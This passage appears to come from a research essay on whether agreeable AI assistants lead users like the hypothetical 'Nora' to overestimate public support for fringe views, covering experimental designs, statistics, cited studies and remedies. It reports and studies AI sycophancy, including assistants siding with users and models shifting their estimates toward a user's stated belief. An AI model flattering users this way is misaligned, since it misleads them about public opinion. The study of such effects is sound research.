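r = Σ(h − mean h)(e − mean e) / √[Σ(h − mean h)² × Σ(e − mean e)²]

Nora's errors, from top to bottom of the table, are +10, +15, −5 and −10. The formula gives −5 / √(1 × 425), or −0.24. A positive result would mean that she overestimates support for the views she holds more than for those she rejects. Hers is negative because her errors average zero on the views she holds and +5 on the others, even though her estimate of support for abolishing cash is twice the actual figure.

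The measures disagree partly because the people in the table overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. Real people do this too, as 3,906 Americans did in a 2025 YouGov experiment for most of the groups they were asked about, such as transgender people and car owners. One explanation is that people who are unsure of a group's size shift their estimate towards the size they would expect of groups in general. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that small groups also stand out in perception and memory. Under either explanation, Nora's error on cash doesn't come purely from projecting her own view onto others.

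*Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* reports a real case of such disagreement. Very liberal Americans underestimated public support for climate policies by 22 percentage points, and very conservative Americans underestimated it by 33. The difference fits a false consensus effect, but every demographic group guessed at least 20 points too low.

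For the hypothesis about assistants, the best main outcome is the average estimate of support among people who hold the view, compared between randomly assigned groups. True support is the same for every group, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error from another's. They need the true figure only to tell whether a change makes people more or less accurate.

The gap between supporters' and opponents' estimates could mislead researchers, because opponents talk to agreeable assistants too. If opponents' average estimate of support for abolishing cash fell from 20% to 12% and supporters' stayed at 25%, the gap would grow from 5 points to 13. The correlation is useful in a study of many views only if those views are about equally popular, because otherwise it also reflects the general tendency to overestimate small groups. Krueger and Clement left out statements that fewer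 than 20% or more than 80% of people endorsed, so they didn't test the correlation on fringe views.

### Seven groups

Everyone in the main experiment would hold a fringe view, and chance would decide which of seven groups each person joined.

| Group | What participants do | Compare with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | Go straight to the questions | | |
| Unrelated chat | Talk to an assistant about travel | No chat | The effect of chatting with an assistant at all |
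| Default | Discuss their view with an assistant as shipped | Unrelated chat | What ordinary use does |
| Balanced | Discuss it with an assistant told to give both sides | Unrelated chat | The effect of a fair discussion |
| Agreeable | Discuss it with an assistant told to take their side | Balanced | The effect of agreement |
| True figure | Have the balanced chat, with true support stated | Balanced | The effect of knowing the figure |
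| Agreeing human | Discuss it with a person who takes their side | Agreeable | Whether the source matters |

The default group matters most for judging today's products. It is better compared with a group that has an unrelated chat than with one that has no chat, because talking to an assistant about any topic might put people in a good mood or make them think about technology. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used such a control in a study of 4,088 Americans. A quarter of them talked with AI models about travel, and the rest discussed 65 policy proposals.

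But people in the default group also spend several minutes thinking about their view, which could change their estimates even if the assistant said little. The agreeable and balanced groups both do this, so comparing them removes that influence. The two assistants should be equally warm and write replies of similar length. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave their sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots identical instructions on tone and format, and varied only how the chatbots responded to users' views (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*).

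A balanced chat may lower estimates, since objections remind people that others disagree. If the agreeable group guesses 3 points higher than the balanced group, researchers need the unrelated chat to tell whether agreement raised estimates or objections lowered them. Only the assistant in the true-figure group should mention public opinion. That group also provides a check on the method, because if even stating the figure doesn't change people's estimates, the lack of an effect in the other groups is weak evidence that agreement has none.

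Whether a human partner's agreement counts as evidence depends on how participants think the researchers chose that person. Agreement from a randomly chosen adult is evidence, and under the urn formula it should raise Nora's estimate by about 3 points. If she knows that the researchers picked someone who shares her view, the agreement is no evidence and her estimate should not change. The fairest match to an assistant is probably a partner introduced as someone who shares her view. This partner could send replies drafted by the agreeable assistant, so that both groups read similar arguments. If estimates rose equally in both groups, familiarity would be a better explanation than special trust in machines.

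### Does conviction carry the effect?

The earlier formula split the change in Nora's estimate into a part that passes through her conviction (a × b) and a direct part (d). Researchers often try to separate such parts with mediation analysis. Here they would measure conviction and estimates after the chat, then calculate how much of the rise in estimates goes along with the rise in conviction.

The researchers have randomised the chat but not the conviction, so b may look larger than it is. People who are confident by temperament may be surer of their views and also guess that more people share them. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) show in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* that when conviction and the outcome are both yes-or-no measures, researchers who randomise only the chat can't even tell whether the part of the effect that passes through conviction is positive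 or negative. They have to assume that nothing else influences both conviction and the outcome, and the experiment can't test that.

Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, show that without further assumptions, checking only whether the chat raises conviction can neither establish nor rule out that the chat changes estimates through conviction. Suppose a chat makes half the participants 10 points surer, but their estimates don't depend on how sure they are. The other half become no surer, though each extra point of conviction would have raised their estimates by half a point. The average effect of the chat on conviction (a) is 5, and the average effect of conviction on estimates (b) is 0.25. Multiplying them suggests that conviction adds 1.25 points to the average estimate, although it adds nothing to any participant's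 estimate.

Conviction can also raise the average estimate when the average change in conviction is zero. For example, the chat might make half the participants 10 points surer and the other half 10 points less sure. If each point of conviction adds 0.5 points to estimates in the first group and has no effect in the second, the average estimate rises by 2.5 points. An average change of zero would therefore rule out this route only if the chat made nobody less sure.

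A better design changes conviction separately. Researchers can't set someone's conviction to an exact level, but they can influence it, which Imai and colleagues call an encouragement. For example, a random half of each of the agreeable and balanced groups could also read a short text with new arguments for their view and nothing about what other people think. If the text made people 10 points surer and raised their estimates by 2 points, b would be about 0.2. Suppose the agreeable chat made people 4 points surer than the balanced one and raised their estimates by 3 points more. Conviction would account for 0.8 of those 3 points (4 × 0.2), and the direct effect for the other 2.2.

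This works only if the text affects estimates through conviction alone. New arguments could also make the view feel more familiar, as Jim's repeated statements did, and the calculation would then overstate the effect of conviction. The result also applies only to people whose conviction the text can change. It would be useful to add an assistant that validates people without offering facts. In Rathje's experiments, such validation didn't make attitudes more extreme. If it didn't change conviction either, any rise in estimates would probably come directly from the validation.

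### Asking the question

Small changes in the wording of a question could affect people's estimates more than an assistant does. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013), in *False Consensus About False Consensus*, asked 104 people to estimate how common ten characteristics were, such as smoking or believing in God. Some estimated the share of people with each characteristic, some the share without it, and some both. For several characteristics, the question format determined whether people seemed to show false consensus or false uniqueness.

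Galesic and colleagues suggest that people try to recall acquaintances who fit the question but miss some of them. Imagine that 20% of Nora's acquaintances support abolishing cash and that she recalls four fifths of whichever group the question mentions. If the question is about supporters, she answers 16%. If it is about opponents, she answers 64%, which implies 36% support. If she has to give both shares and make them add up to 100%, the omissions cancel out and she answers 20%, so asking for both is the safest choice.

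The question also has to name the group whose views participants are estimating. "Adults living in this country" suits the hypothesis if a good survey of them exists. Estimates about "other participants" are easier to check, but online participants can differ greatly from the national population. In the study by Galesic and colleagues, for example, 28% of participants called religion an important part of their daily lives, compared with 64% in a national survey. A separate question about people the participant meets in person would show whether an assistant changes estimates for the country, for acquaintances, or for both.

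Some people may give a high estimate just to show support for their side. Paying for accuracy discourages this, and Conlon and Schwardmann have used a small bonus for close guesses about other participants. Researchers could promise this kind of bonus to a random half of each group. If the agreeable assistant raised only the unpaid estimates, it probably changed what people like to say rather than what they believe. Payment also gives people a reason to look up the answer, so the question needs a time limit.

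For some questions there is no known answer to pay for. No survey may exist of Nora's payment forum, and nobody can check whether she honestly reported her own view. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum deals with both problems by asking everyone for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. The first part of the score is:

answer score = ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

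If 10% of participants say they would abolish cash and the average prediction (a geometric mean) was 7%, each of those supporters scores ln(10/7), or 0.36. Those who would keep cash score ln(90/93), or −0.03. Participants therefore score higher for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. A supporter has reason to expect that her answer will be one of these, because she knows of one supporter, herself, whom others haven't counted. Her best strategy is therefore to answer honestly, as long as others do too.

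The second part rewards accurate predictions:

prediction score = Σ actual share × ln(predicted share / actual share)

The sum covers both answers. If true support is 10%, a prediction of 10% scores 0, 20% scores −0.04 and 30% scores −0.12. Few participants will follow the mathematics, so researchers can only tell them that honest answers earn the most, and rely on them to believe it. The agreeable chat may also change predictions, so researchers should score everyone against the same pool of answers. Otherwise the same answer could earn different amounts in different groups.

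People who have already given one estimate may repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide a real effect. The first estimate should therefore come a week or more before the chat, among many other questions. Nguyen and colleagues had each participant give their own view of 50 statements and say whether most people would agree, a format that would make the important item hard to notice. A few participants could skip the first estimate to show whether giving it affects the second.

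A long list also makes it harder to guess the study's purpose. Someone who has just been flattered for their views on cash and then has to estimate how many people agree may work out what the researchers expect. Conlon and Schwardmann told participants that chatbots might differ in conversational style, but not that they differed in sycophancy. Researchers can ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about and check whether those who guessed correctly gave different estimates.

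Participants should also rate how sure they are of their estimate. If the chat only made them less certain about public opinion, they might move a low guess towards the middle, which would look like a rise in perceived consensus. In that case, people who oppose the view would also raise their estimates of its support. If the assistant instead made people feel that many others agree with them, opponents should lower those estimates.

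### Finding people with rare views

Random clicking, which may have affected the Sandy Hook figures, matters more the rarer the view is. Suppose 2% of attentive people hold a view and 5% of respondents click at random between yes and no. The survey will record 4.4% in favour (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 50), and more than half of that group will be random clickers. If the random clickers estimate on average that 50% of people share the view, and the real holders estimate 20%, the average for the whole group will be 37%.

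Randomisation spreads the clickers evenly between groups, so they would hide a real effect of the assistant rather than create a false one. If only 43% of a group can respond to the treatment, the average effect falls to 43% of its size among those who can. Asking about the view again on another day removes about half of the clickers, and asking people to explain it in their own words should remove most of the rest.

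Studying a view that one adult in ten holds requires a lot of recruiting, because researchers have to question about ten people to find one who holds it. They can recruit far fewer people by studying many views at once. If people each consider 40 statements, each supported by 10% of the public, and their answers are independent, they will agree with four on average, and only 1.5% will agree with none (0.9⁴⁰). Nearly everyone will therefore have some fringe view to discuss. The list also helps researchers spot people who click at random, since they will agree with about 20 statements. Real opinions are not independent, so more than 1.5% would agree with none, but researchers would still need far fewer recruits than if they studied one view.

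However, most of these opinions would be casual. Someone who ticks "abolish cash" on a list has less at stake than someone who has argued for it for years. Researchers should also recruit people strongly committed to such opinions, perhaps through forums, and report that group's results separately.

Participants may start with very different estimates of how many people share their views. In a study of how people understand words, *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, participants tended to expect about two thirds of others to agree with them, even when almost nobody did. Researchers should plan to compare people who begin near two thirds with people who begin near the truth, because the two groups may react differently to an assistant.

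Simulated participants can't replace real people in measuring this effect. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) had ten language models act as participants in 12 well-known experiments, including one on false consensus. The models matched the human findings only partly and inconsistently, and larger models weren't reliably better.

### How many participants

The number needed depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For a comparison of two equal groups, the standard formula is:

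participants per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect²

To have an 80% chance (z = 0.84) of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations while limiting false alarms to 5% (z = 1.96), researchers need about 1,570 people per group. An effect of that size is 2.5 points if estimates have a standard deviation of 25. Seven groups would require about 11,000 people.

A first estimate reduces this number because it accounts for much of the difference between people who always guess high and those who always guess low. If the first and second estimates correlate at r, researchers multiply the number by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.7 cuts it to about 800 people per group, or 5,600 in all.

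It is unclear whether a correlation of 0.7 is realistic. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Participants' initial loneliness strongly predicted their final loneliness, with a regression coefficient of 0.88. But the study measured loneliness with a questionnaire of several items, and a single guess about public opinion is probably less stable. If the correlation is 0.5, each group needs about 1,180 people.

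Random clickers raise the number of people needed much more. If they made up 57% of each group, as in the example, a real effect of 0.1 would be measured as 0.043. The number needed would then rise from 800 to about 4,300, and careful screening is cheaper than recruiting that many extra people.

Even then, the study could easily miss a small effect. Conlon and Schwardmann's results for everyday decisions are consistent with an effect of up to about 0.035 standard deviations per person from the more agreeable assistant. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 12,800 people per group, or 6,500 with a good first estimate. A study with 800 people per group makes sense mainly if fringe views are more susceptible than everyday decisions, or if people chat for longer than three minutes.

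### Weeks of use

Measuring one conversation can't show whether small effects add up, so a longer study is needed. The earlier figure of 9 points after ten chats applies only if none of the gain fades. If each chat adds 0.9 points but half of the accumulated gain fades before the next one, Nora's total never exceeds 1.8 points, however many chats she has.

The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is the best existing model. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans discussed personal subjects every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Users felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic one, but their certainty about their views stayed flat or fell slightly, and was not significantly higher than with the neutral chatbot. This is some evidence against the idea that conviction builds up steadily. However, participants could choose from 16 topics, so they may not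 have returned to the same one, and the chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations. A trial to test the hypothesis would have people discuss the same view repeatedly with an assistant that remembers it.

The same trial gives some evidence on whether assistants replace human company. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent just as much time with others. The time measure doesn't cover what they talked about. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with 592 people, those who had discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic chatbot were more likely to feel they had talked it through enough. Nora could see her friends as often as before but stop mentioning cash to them. A long trial should therefore ask participants to note whom they discussed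 the view with and whether those people agreed.

The trial also needs a group that doesn't use a chatbot. Loneliness and time spent with others both fell in the trial by Fang and colleagues, but everyone used ChatGPT, so the researchers couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the cause. Heavier users socialised less, but they had chosen how long to chat, so this doesn't show that chatting was the cause. Outside events can change people's estimates of public opinion at least as easily. For example, a politician's speech about cash could raise everyone's estimate in the middle of a trial.

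A control group can do a different daily task so that both groups have a similar routine. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the control group played word games for three weeks. Both groups spent at least ten minutes on their task on about 6.6 days a week, so fairly demanding schedules are feasible. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness or relationships, though its users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after the first and second weeks.

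Many people in the comparison group will already use assistants at home. If they discuss the view with them, the two groups become more alike and the measured effect will be smaller than the real one. Researchers can ask participants not to discuss it, and ask afterwards whether they did.

Participants should give their final estimate of how many people share their views at least a week after the last chat, because the effect of repetition on the Princeton students appeared only after a delay. Asking for an estimate every week would encourage people to repeat their earlier answers. Each participant could instead give one estimate before the trial and one at a random time during or after it, and researchers could still track the average from week to week.

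### Chat logs

Records of real conversations can show how often the suspected cause occurs, which experiments can't. Researchers could find messages in which users state an opinion, match these opinions to survey figures, and compare how often assistants agree with views held by 5%, 30% and 70% of the public. They could also count how often an assistant says that many people share the user's view, which Moore and colleagues did not label in their logs.

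Software would have to do most of this labelling, and its mistakes matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1% of replies contain such a claim, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the other replies. Only about 15% of the flagged replies would contain the claim. Human raters would have to check a large sample before anyone could trust the total.

Logs are much weaker evidence about what users believe. Few people type an estimate of public support into a chat, and those who do are probably not typical. If Nora writes "everyone hates coins" more often in March than in January, the assistant may have persuaded her, or she may have read about a protest. People who think most others agree with them may also state their views more confidently, and so receive more agreement from assistants. This would produce a correlation between receiving agreement and believing one's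 views are widely shared, even if assistants had no effect on that belief.

Researchers can partly solve this by asking people's permission to combine their logs with surveys taken before and after several weeks of use. They would then know each person's estimates and what the assistant said, but not what the estimates would have been without it. Estimating that requires random assignment, and logs from a randomised trial could help explain its result. For example, if the default assistant had no effect, the logs would show whether it had agreed with people without changing their estimates or had rarely agreed with them.

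## Assistants that tell users what others think

An assistant could also make Nora's estimate more accurate, by telling her that about one adult in ten wants to abolish cash. This is easy if it can look up a good survey. For many opinions no such survey exists, so it has to guess from its training text. Whether a guess helps depends on how wrong it is and how much weight she gives it:

new error = (1 − w) × her error + w × the assistant's error

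Here w is how far Nora moves towards the assistant's estimate, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Her own estimate is 10 points too high. If the assistant's estimate is 4 points too high and she moves halfway, her error falls to 7 points. If it is 20 points too high and she moves halfway, her error grows to 15. But an estimate that is 20 points too high would help someone who overestimates support for a conspiracy theory by 53 points, because moving halfway would reduce their error to about 37.

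### How good the guesses are

Models are good at predicting everyday norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) compared models' predictions with 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate various behaviors are in various places, such as crying on a bus. GPT-4.5's predictions were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. Three later models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic beat between 96% and 98.7% of participants.

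The comparison favours the models because they were asked to predict the average rating, while people gave their own. Someone who sees nothing wrong with crying on a bus, but knows that others do, therefore counts as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared norm anyway, which is plausible for crying on a bus but less so for a political opinion. The models also shared some of their errors, so asking a second assistant is a weak check on the first.

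*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action worldwide* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) tested something closer to Nora's question. In a survey covering 125 countries, 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but people thought that only 43% were. Four models predicted the perceived figure for each country. Given only the country's name, they were off by 8 to 13 points on average. When they were also given the share who were actually willing, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from about 8 points to 5, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 9 to 14. Predictions were worse for poorer countries and those with less internet access.

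These models were predicting what people think others believe, and in this case people are badly wrong. An assistant that gave a user the perceived figure would repeat the public's mistake. To correct the user, it needs the actual figure and has to distinguish it from the perceived one.

Models have done worse at estimating some actual opinions. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) compared models' predictions during the 2024 US presidential campaign with five polls. All nine model versions overestimated how many people viewed Kamala Harris favourably. Their median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o's was over 80%. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller, at 5% to 10%. Internet access didn't consistently help, though today's assistants may make better use of it.

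One reason to expect errors is that models learn from what people write, and people don't write down everything they think. In the simulated group discussions by YS, 80% of the characters privately opposed a policy, but most didn't say so. When the researcher asked those opponents how many others privately agreed with them, the average answer was 66% with GPT-4o-mini and 49% with GPT-4o. A model could make a similar mistake about cash. People who are excited about digital payments probably write about them far more than people who are content with cash, so an assistant may well overestimate how many people share Nora's view.

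Developers may be able to tell when an assistant's guess about public opinion is unreliable. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's predictions with a large US survey on 84 policy questions, and found that the question and the demographic group are enough to roughly predict the model's accuracy. An assistant could then give a range, or no figure, where its guesses tend to be poor.

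### Models' own false consensus effect

Models' estimates of what others think can also favour whichever side the model is on. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2025) gave four models the stories that Ross and colleagues had used with Stanford students. When free to choose, the models nearly always picked the same option in most stories, so there was no second group to compare. The researchers therefore told each model that it had chosen a particular option and asked what percentage of people would agree.

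All four models showed a false consensus effect in at least three of the four stories. The gap averaged about 11 points across all models and stories, smaller than the students' average. Companies have since replaced these models, which date from early 2024 or before.

A second experiment is more relevant to long conversations. Before asking for the estimate, Choi and colleagues gave the models reasons for or against the option they had supposedly chosen. The table shows the resulting gaps, in percentage points, for the story about signing a release for a supermarket commercial.

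| Model | No reasons | Reasons for the model's choice | Reasons against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.3 | 20.0 | −9.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.5 | 29.0 | −29.5 |
| LLaMA 2 | 1.0 | 20.0 | −3.3 |
| Mixtral | 40.5 | 47.9 | −33.0 |

A negative gap means that the estimates followed the reasons instead of the choice. If the two effects add up, the gap is the choice's effect plus the reasons' effect when the reasons support the choice, and the choice's effect minus the reasons' effect when they oppose it. Solving for each effect and averaging over the models gives about 24 points for the reasons and about 5 for the choice. The same calculation for the story about space spending gives about 8 and 3.

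Nora's conversations are full of reasons for abolishing cash, many of them written by the assistant. If she asks how many people agree with her, those reasons could raise its estimate. But the tested models' estimates were unstable. An irrelevant passage raised LLaMA 2's gap in the supermarket story from 1 point to 37, so the 24 points may partly reflect sensitivity to any added text. Having the models reason at length before answering often reduced the gap, but sometimes increased it.

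Choi and colleagues assigned the opinion to the model, whereas in a real chat the user holds the opinion. No published experiment appears to have tested whether an assistant's estimate of public support for a view rises when the user says they hold it. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) came closest in *BASIL*. They asked models how likely various outcomes were, with and without a user who said "I believe" the outcome would occur. Some questions were about how a conversation would end or whether an action was moral. Others were about whether people in a given country would find an action acceptable, which is close to a question about public opinion.

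All six models shifted their estimates towards the user's belief. The average shift would raise an initial estimate of 20% to about 22% with Claude Haiku 4.5, 27% with GPT-4o-mini and 44% with the smallest Llama model. Some of this shift is reasonable because a person's belief is weak evidence. To account for this, Atwell and colleagues also attributed the belief to a third person, and GPT-4o-mini still showed most of its shift. However, their results combine all three kinds of question, and the probability that an action is acceptable is not the same as the share of people who accept it.

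The missing test would be easy to run. Researchers could have three users ask an assistant, in separate conversations, what share of adults would abolish cash. One user would support the idea, one would oppose it and one would give no opinion. Each user could then ask again after an hour of friendly discussion.

### Chatbots that speak for the other party

An AI assistant can be a poor guide to public opinion and still be useful. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, people talked to a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party. At the start, Democrats underestimated how favourable Republicans' environmental attitudes were. Republicans averaged 3.73 on a five-point scale, which is mildly favourable, but Democrats guessed 1.49 standard deviations too low, which put the average Republican on the unfavourable side. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were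 off by only 0.24 standard deviations.

The chatbots were more extreme than the people they represented. The Republican chatbot scored 3.08, well below real Republicans' score but above what Democrats had guessed, so Democrats who moved their guesses towards it became more accurate.

That doesn't explain why Republicans also improved. Their chatbot exaggerated Democrats' attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations, so it was less accurate than they were. But if their initial estimates were too low, the chatbot's exaggeration could have offset their error. Under the earlier formula, someone who starts 0.24 too low and moves 30% of the way towards a source that is 0.56 too high ends up almost exactly right (0.7 × −0.24 + 0.3 × 0.56 = 0). If they trusted the source completely, they would end up 0.56 too high.

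This part of the research had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice. The researchers' later experiments had control groups but measured warmth towards the other party, not accuracy. A five-minute chat raised Democrats' warmth towards Republicans by almost 10 points out of 100, but only about 1 point of that remained a week later. In another experiment, people chose between talking to a real member of the other party and thinking about their own death for three minutes. Of those who had talked to such a chatbot about immigration, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had talked about cats and dogs.

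In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to Nora's. They had 1,983 American partisans write down their position on an issue of their choice and rate how much Democrats and Republicans would agree with it. Participants then discussed the issue with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Afterwards, they gave the ratings again.

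The comparison group talked to a chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party and agreed with them. Compared with this group, people whose chatbot claimed to belong to the other party and agreed with them saw that party as 11.3 points closer to their own position. People whose chatbot claimed to belong to their own party but disagreed with them saw their party as 5.4 points further away. Participants' own positions hardly changed. A chatbot's agreement or disagreement can therefore change how much agreement people expect from a group even when their own views hardly change, which is the direct route (d) in the formula for Nora's estimate. But an ordinary assistant doesn't claim to belong to the group, as these chatbots did.

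At least four weeks later, only one effect remained. People who had encountered disagreement from their own side still saw their party as 3.9 points further away. Disagreement from an unexpected source may be more memorable than agreement, though one lasting effect among several could be due to chance. The experiment also had no group without a political chat, so it can't show whether an agreeing ally raises people's estimates or leaves them unchanged.

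### Telling people the true figure

Researchers outside AI have been correcting people's beliefs about what others do since the mid-1980s, when Perkins and Berkowitz started what health researchers call norms correction. Studies had found that people overestimate how common unhealthy habits are. Norms-correction campaigns are closer to Nora's case than the climate research is, because they tell heavy drinkers that fewer people share their habit than they think.

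Papers disagree about how well the campaigns work. *The evolution of social norms interventions for health promotion* describes correcting misperceived norms as a proven way to reduce harms such as drinking, smoking and drink-driving. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* reports that interventions based on social norms have only small effects on behaviour.

Beliefs seem easier to change than behaviour. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) analyses survey data in which a message stating the true level of support for climate action changed people's beliefs about that support by 0.35 standard deviations, but their intentions by less than 0.01. People who had underestimated support the most raised their estimates the most. Powdthavee and Geiger likewise describe the evidence on such corrections as mixed, and strongest where people are furthest from the truth.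 Telling users the true level of support might therefore substantially change the estimates of those who wrongly think they are in the majority, but have little effect on their behaviour.

It is less clear how long a corrected estimate lasts. The closest evidence comes from efforts to improve how partisans feel about each other. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* reports that the effects of brief online treatments shrank substantially within two weeks, and that the effects of single conversations between partisans had faded after three months. People may retain a number more easily than a warm feeling, and an assistant can repeat the number whenever the subject comes up.

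Which figure an assistant reports also matters. In *(Mis)estimation of the modal number of desired sexual partners*, men who learned the most common answer to a question about how many partners people want gave lower numbers themselves, while learning the average had no detectable effect. Suppose 10% of people would abolish cash, 65% would keep it, and 25% aren't sure. If an assistant told Nora only the first figure, she might think that 90% firmly disagree with her.

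True figures can pressure people who were doing nothing wrong. A high-school student in a focus group for *Dealing with Alcohol-Related Posts on Social Media* pointed out that a message that most young people have 0 to 4 drinks also implies that most young people drink. Non-drinkers might take it as a reason to start. *Water Treatment Practices and Misperceived Social Norms* attributes conformity partly to fear of punishment or isolation and partly to a wish to belong. If Nora learns that she is in a small minority, she may drop a reasonable idea or stop mentioning it, as the spiral of silence predicts.

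She also can't tell from the figure alone whether she is right. Widespread opposition is better evidence against a proposal if people have studied it and reached their opinions independently. Many people who want to keep cash may never have considered the alternative. An assistant should therefore treat public support and the idea's merits as separate questions, and give the figure when it is useful, such as when she starts planning a petition.

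### Less agreement, more voices or a warning

Other remedies target the assistant's agreement instead of the user's estimate of how many people share their views. The simplest is to make the assistant less agreeable by default. The main drawback is that people may not like it. Kim and colleagues found that participants were less satisfied with conversations that challenged their expectations, even though the quality of discussion was as good or better.

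Disagreement can also harden opinions. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, moderates seemed more open to a chatbot's arguments, while some people with more extreme views became entrenched when it disagreed. This observation comes from an exploratory reading of the conversations. In other research, chatbots that argued against conspiracy theories weakened even firm beliefs, perhaps because they relied on facts, while the chatbots in the 2025 study argued from political values.

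Removing the compliments but keeping the agreement could make the problem worse. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) reports that many participants were sceptical of an assistant that both complimented them and adapted to their opinions. They seemed more likely to take its agreement as genuine when it adapted in a neutral tone. An assistant that tells Nora her case is sound might therefore persuade her more if it doesn't also compliment her.

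Balanced answers avoid this by also giving Nora the case for keeping cash. Even the default assistant's partly balanced advice narrowed the gap between the two sides in the experiment on everyday decisions. But an answer with three arguments for each side could suggest that the public is evenly divided. If one person in ten holds the view, that impression would be further from the truth than Nora's own guess. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers draw this conclusion, but adding the survey figure would prevent it.

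In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the single assistant with several characters who answer side by side, such as a sceptic, an optimist and a fact checker. Nora would then see disagreement without having to ask for it. This would take more reading and effort, and users may learn to ignore a sceptic who objects to everything. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know little about how people use such systems over time.

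A group of AI characters could also distort users' sense of consensus more than a single assistant does. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Song and others in which a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did, and they warn that a one-sided group could manufacture conformity. Even a varied group can look like a small poll. If one of four characters supports abolishing cash, the group shows 25% support when the true share is 10%. Matching the true share with one supporter would take ten characters, and few people want ten replies to every message.

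Warnings take less effort, and *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) shows that they can make an assistant less persuasive. The study used ChatGPT to try to change the minds of 2,144 Americans, each of whom held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among people who first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less. Warned participants also wrote more and argued more.

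The chatbot was telling the truth in these conversations, so the warning made people less likely to accept an accurate correction. The share who abandoned their mistaken belief entirely fell from 34% to 22%. Warned participants also trusted AI slightly less and were less willing to use it again to challenge their opinions. If Nora read such a warning, she might discount the survey figure as well as the assistant's compliments.

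A warning about sycophancy may be less effective than the partisan warnings DiGiuseppe and Robison tested, because people would have to distrust a source that agrees with them. The partisan warnings were about an opponent, which gave people a motive to resist. A vaguer message, that AI models have biases which their developers try to correct, protected people significantly less. In the simulations of delusional spirals, warned users also did much better than unwarned ones, but these simulated users reasoned perfectly and had no wish to be right.

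A more useful warning would tell Nora how often the assistant agrees with people who hold rare views. In the earlier example, she underestimated that rate, which added 10 points to her estimate of public support. Developers could measure and publish this rate. Unlike a general warning about bias, it would give her no reason to distrust the assistant when it quotes a survey.
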